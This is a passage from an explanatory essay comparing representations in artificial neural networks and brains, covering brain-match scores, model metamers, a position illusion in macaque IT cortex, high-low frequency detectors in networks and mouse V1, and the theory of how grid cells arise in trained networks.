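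The 36 language models are also not independent, because many belong to the same families, such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and some are retrained copies of others in the sample. Models that perform better tend to be larger and trained on more text, so size or training data may explain their better match, rather than performance itself. Chance CKA scores tend to rise with a model's effective number of dimensions, though this effect should be small with almost 25,000 photographs per person.

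Shen and colleagues also tracked models during training. In the vision models, the match to the brain reached about 85% of its maximum after a fifth of training, while accuracy rose more gradually. In the language models, the match levelled off after about a tenth of training, when test scores were only about halfway to their maximum. The 2025 version of the paper suggested that brain-like representations might be a necessary step towards high performance. The 2026 version more cautiously calls them a correlate of learning that emerges early, after statistical tests in which past brain match predicted later performance better than past performance predicted later brain match.

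Chen and Bonner's result suggests a simpler explanation for this timing. If a few broad dimensions produce most of the match and networks learn them first, the match will level off while the networks are still learning finer distinctions. Researchers could test this by tracking the most widely shared dimensions separately during training.

In this larger comparison, Shen and colleagues grouped models by how well they matched each of 180 brain regions, and the groups mostly followed architecture. But they measured the match at eight depths in each model, so the groups could partly reflect where brain-like features sit in a network rather than which features it has.

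### Pictures that only a network finds identical

The LessWrong post *Do deep neural networks have brain-like representations?* discusses these comparisons because similar representations could make it easier to find human concepts inside an AI system. Agreement on ordinary photographs isn't enough for that purpose, because two systems can agree on every photograph in a test and still differ in which changes to a picture they ignore.

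Suppose a layer has a single unit that adds two pixel values. It gives the same response, 4, to the pixel pairs (3, 1), (2, 2) and (100, −96), so no later layer can tell them apart. Larger networks also discard differences, and researchers can search for them. Starting from noise x, they adjust the picture to minimise

‖a(x) − a(x₀)‖²

where x₀ is a natural picture and a gives the activity of a chosen layer. When the difference is close to zero, x is a metamer of x₀ for that layer, meaning a physically different stimulus that produces the same response.

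Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made such stimuli for networks that process images and sounds. People could often recognise metamers made from early layers, but those from late layers usually looked or sounded like noise. This happened in networks trained with and without labels. Training networks to resist small, deliberately misleading changes made their metamers easier to recognise, but people still recognised them less reliably than the networks did.

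Like people, other networks often failed to recognise these metamers. When other networks could recognise a model's metamers, people generally could too. This fits well with Chen and Bonner's findings, since in both studies the parts peculiar to one network were the least humanlike. Those parts still affect what the network treats as the same object, even when they barely affect how well it matches the brain on ordinary photographs.

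### Where an object seems to be

Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2026), in *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks*, found that brains and networks represent position differently. Both contain information about position, since a linear regression could predict an object's horizontal position from monkey IT cortex with a correlation of about 0.60 and from VGG16 with a correlation of 0.84. But in ordinary pictures an object's true and apparent positions are nearly the same, so this comparison can't show which of them a system represents.

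The researchers separated the two with an illusion called the motion aftereffect. People watched stripes drift right or left for 30 seconds, with shorter repeats later, then saw a stationary object for a tenth of a second and clicked where its centre had been. After rightward motion, they placed it on average 0.20 degrees further left than before, and after leftward motion, 0.13 degrees further right. Their vertical judgements did not shift consistently.

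In monkeys, position estimates from IT activity also shifted against the direction of the earlier motion, although the object's image hadn't moved. Standard feedforward networks, recurrent networks and recent video networks showed no such shift. IT cortex therefore seems to represent something closer to where an object appears to be than to where its image falls. (The people reported what they saw and the monkeys provided the recordings, so the study compares the direction of the effect across species, not the exact size.)

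The feedforward networks could not have passed this test because each computes a fixed function of the current picture and so gives the same answer whatever came before. The video networks can combine information over time, so their failure is more informative. The shift appeared when Yakubovskaya and colleagues applied changes measured in IT cortex to the networks' features. But those changes came from the brain data they were meant to explain, so it remains unclear what kind of training would produce them.

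### Fine detail on one side, coarse on the other

Overall scores can hide agreement as well as disagreement about individual features. High-low frequency detectors, which researchers found first in image networks and then in a similar form in mouse V1, allow a closer comparison. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* traces how InceptionV1 builds them. Their input comes mainly from two groups of earlier units, one for fine texture and one for coarse texture. In simplified form, a detector computes

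r = max(0, Σ_p s(p) [H(p) − L(p)])

where H(p) and L(p) are the amounts of fine and coarse texture at place p, and s(p) is positive on one side of the receptive field and negative on the other. Let s be 1 on the left and −1 on the right. Fine texture on the left and coarse texture on the right give 1 + 1 = 2. Fine texture on both sides gives 1 − 1 = 0, and reversing the original picture gives a negative total, which the max turns into zero.

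All the detectors take input from the same two groups, but each arranges them at a different angle. The next layer uses the detectors mainly to help find object boundaries. Many of the boundary units in that layer respond similarly whichever side has the finer texture.

Similar detectors appear in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. A version of AlexNet trained on pictures of places also had some likely examples. The team examined the weights in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and a ResNet and found the same division into fine and coarse inputs. This is better evidence for universality than similar tuning alone, because it shows that at least part of the algorithm recurs.

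In the mouse study, the responses of real neurons supported the two-part description of the feature, which could otherwise have come from the convolutional predictive network that Ding and colleagues used to design their pictures. Pictures with one fixed part and one textured part evoked 86% of the response to the original set of varied pictures, compared with 31% for pictures made from texture alone. A predictive network with a different architecture produced similar pictures.

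Ding and colleagues then used the predictive network to test whether the cells might help find objects. They searched more than a million crops from photographs of birds whose outlines people had marked. For about half the cells, the border between the two parts of the receptive field matched the bird's outline better in strongly activating crops than in random ones, while for 5% it matched worse.

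With gratings in place of the birds and backgrounds, 99% of the modelled V1 cells preferred a crop containing a boundary. The two sides of the boundary differed only in stripe width for 39% of cells, only in stripe angle for 22%, and in both for 38%. Most simulated simple cells, the classic edge-tuned cells of V1, preferred a single uniform grating. These experiments used modelled responses, so they are weaker evidence than the recordings from live mice.

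Nobody has shown that mice build the feature from separate fine and coarse inputs. The network's detectors also respond to many different coarse patterns, whereas the fixed part of a mouse cell's receptive field needs a particular one. Researchers could show mice the simple test pictures used for InceptionV1, varying the angle of the border and the difference in detail, and compare the mouse cells' tuning curves with the network's.

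Photographers often blur the background, which might explain why image networks learn the feature. That blur can't explain the feature in the mice, whose V1 developed without exposure to photographs. If the two features really are equivalent, natural differences in texture were probably enough to produce the feature in mice, whether they learned it or inherited it through selection.

### When the output code produces the feature

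Grid cells seemed to be an even better example of convergence. Each of these neurons, found in the entorhinal cortex beside the hippocampus, fires when an animal is at any point of a triangular lattice across the floor. Banino and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, trained a recurrent network to track its position from its own movements, and some units developed similar firing patterns. This result alone does not show that any good system for tracking position would have grid cells.

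Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) argued against this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*. They trained more than 11,000 networks and found that most learned to track position, but lattices appeared only with particular choices of output code. The networks that formed lattices had to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, which fire around one location, and the exact shape of those cells' responses mattered. Training a network to report its coordinates, for example, did not produce lattices.

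Sorscher and colleagues explained why in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells through the lens of pattern formation* (2019). Suppose a network is trained to output the activity of place cells with identical responses centred on different points. Training favours hidden units that capture as much of the variation in these targets as possible. The patterns that do this best are waves, as with the principal components of natural images. The waves that capture the most variation are those for which the Fourier transform P(k) of the place-cell response is largest.

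If the response is a Gaussian bump of width s, then

P(k) ∝ e^(−s²k²/2)

This is largest at k = 0, so the broadest patterns win and no lattice spacing stands out. Now subtract a wider bump of width √2 s and equal total size, so that each place cell has a ring of suppression around its centre:

P(k) ∝ e^(−s²k²/2) − e^(−s²k²)

This is zero at k = 0 and largest at k = √(2 ln 2)/s, or about 1.18/s, a wavelength of about 5.3s. Three such waves at 60 degrees to one another add up to a triangular lattice with peaks about 6.2s apart. If activity can't be negative, this combination tends to beat the alternatives. With s = 12 cm, the peaks would be about 74 cm apart.

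The researcher's choice of place-cell response therefore determines whether a lattice forms and what spacing it has. Animals have several groups of grid cells with different spacings, but place-cell responses of a single width favour only one spacing. There is also little evidence that real place cells have the required ring of suppression. High-low frequency detectors are more persuasive in this respect, because they appeared in networks whose objectives had nothing to do with producing them.

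Sorscher and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or do not appear in trained path integrators* that their theory predicts both when grid cells appear and when they don't. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it makes the original networks weaker evidence about the brain, because in the theory the lattice depends on the output code and not on navigation alone.

Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues later trained networks without place-cell targets and obtained lattices with several spacings (*Self-Supervised Learning of Representations for Space Generates Multi-Modular Grid Cells*, 2023). Their objective rewarded properties such as giving different places distinct codes and giving each place the same code whatever route was taken to it. An animal could plausibly benefit from these properties, but the researchers chose them partly because grid cells were already known to have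 them. A more independent test would derive the objective from an animal's survival needs and then check whether lattices still appear.
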